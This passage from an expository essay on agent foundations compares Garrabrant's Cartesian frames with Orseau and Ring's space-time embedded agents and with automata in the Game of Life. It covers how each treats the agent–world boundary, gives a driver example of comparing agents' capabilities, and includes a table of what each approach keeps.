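*Boundaries vs Frames*, a later post by Garrabrant, distinguishes a boundary, which divides objects into inside and outside, from a frame, which divides the world's possible states. Choosing 100 cells of Life as the agent gives a frame, because every state of the grid combines a state of those cells with a state of the rest. But some frames don't correspond to a boundary. Whether an umbrella matches the weather is not located in any object, and an algorithm or a gene may have no single boundary in space. Garrabrant had hoped to find one true underlying way to divide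 states, but came to doubt it would be that simple.

Orseau and Ring's definition fits this form too. The rows are the possible initial strings, the columns are the possible states of the rest of the world, and each pair produces a history. So even their model has a clear boundary at the moment when the programmers choose the initial string.

Frames also allow comparisons between agents. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a driver who can take a seaside road, with values of 1, 5 and 7 in rain, cloud and sun, or a highway worth 5 in any weather. The driver then discovers a country road that is always worth 6. Everything the driver could do before is still possible, with the same results, so the driver with three roads is at least as capable. The mathematics expresses this as a pair of functions $g$ and $h$ that satisfy

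$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f$$

for every option $a$ of the weaker agent and every environment $f$ of the stronger one. The dot and the star give the resulting worlds in the two frames. The function $g$ translates the weaker agent's options into the stronger agent's, and $h$ translates environments in the opposite direction. This compares what the agents could do, not what they will do. The driver with three roads may still take the seaside road in the rain.

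### What the three approaches keep

| Benefit of separation | Space-time embedded agents | Embedded automata | Cartesian frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined alternatives | Kept only for the initial string | Kept for outputs, since the world's rule covers every possible content of the output cells | Kept: each row gives an outcome in each column |
| A solvable optimum | Defined, but with no method for finding it | Weakened: the best policy may need more memory than the automaton has | Absent: a frame need not include any goals |
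| Beliefs unmoved by one's own choice | Kept for the programmers, while the agent may have no beliefs | Depends on the program the automaton runs | Absent: a frame contains no beliefs |
| Comparable agents | Kept for initial strings | Weakened: a new automaton changes the hidden state | Kept, but only for what agents could do |
| Learning guarantees | No agent can match all others everywhere | Proofs cover limits on capacity and the cost of stopping, not accurate predictions | Absent |

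Only Lewandowski and colleagues recover the boundary, because they derive a policy and an environment from rules that include neither. A Cartesian frame describes a division that someone has already made. It assumes the agent can freely pick any row, even if the world is deterministic and only one row will occur. Orseau and Ring do not try to recover a boundary after the first step.

None of the three would locate an agent in an unfamiliar grid, since an empty patch can also meet Lewandowski and colleagues' condition. Locating one would take a further test, perhaps like Kenton and colleagues' causal test, which asks whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A planning program in the Game of Life might change its plan in that case, while an empty patch would not change.
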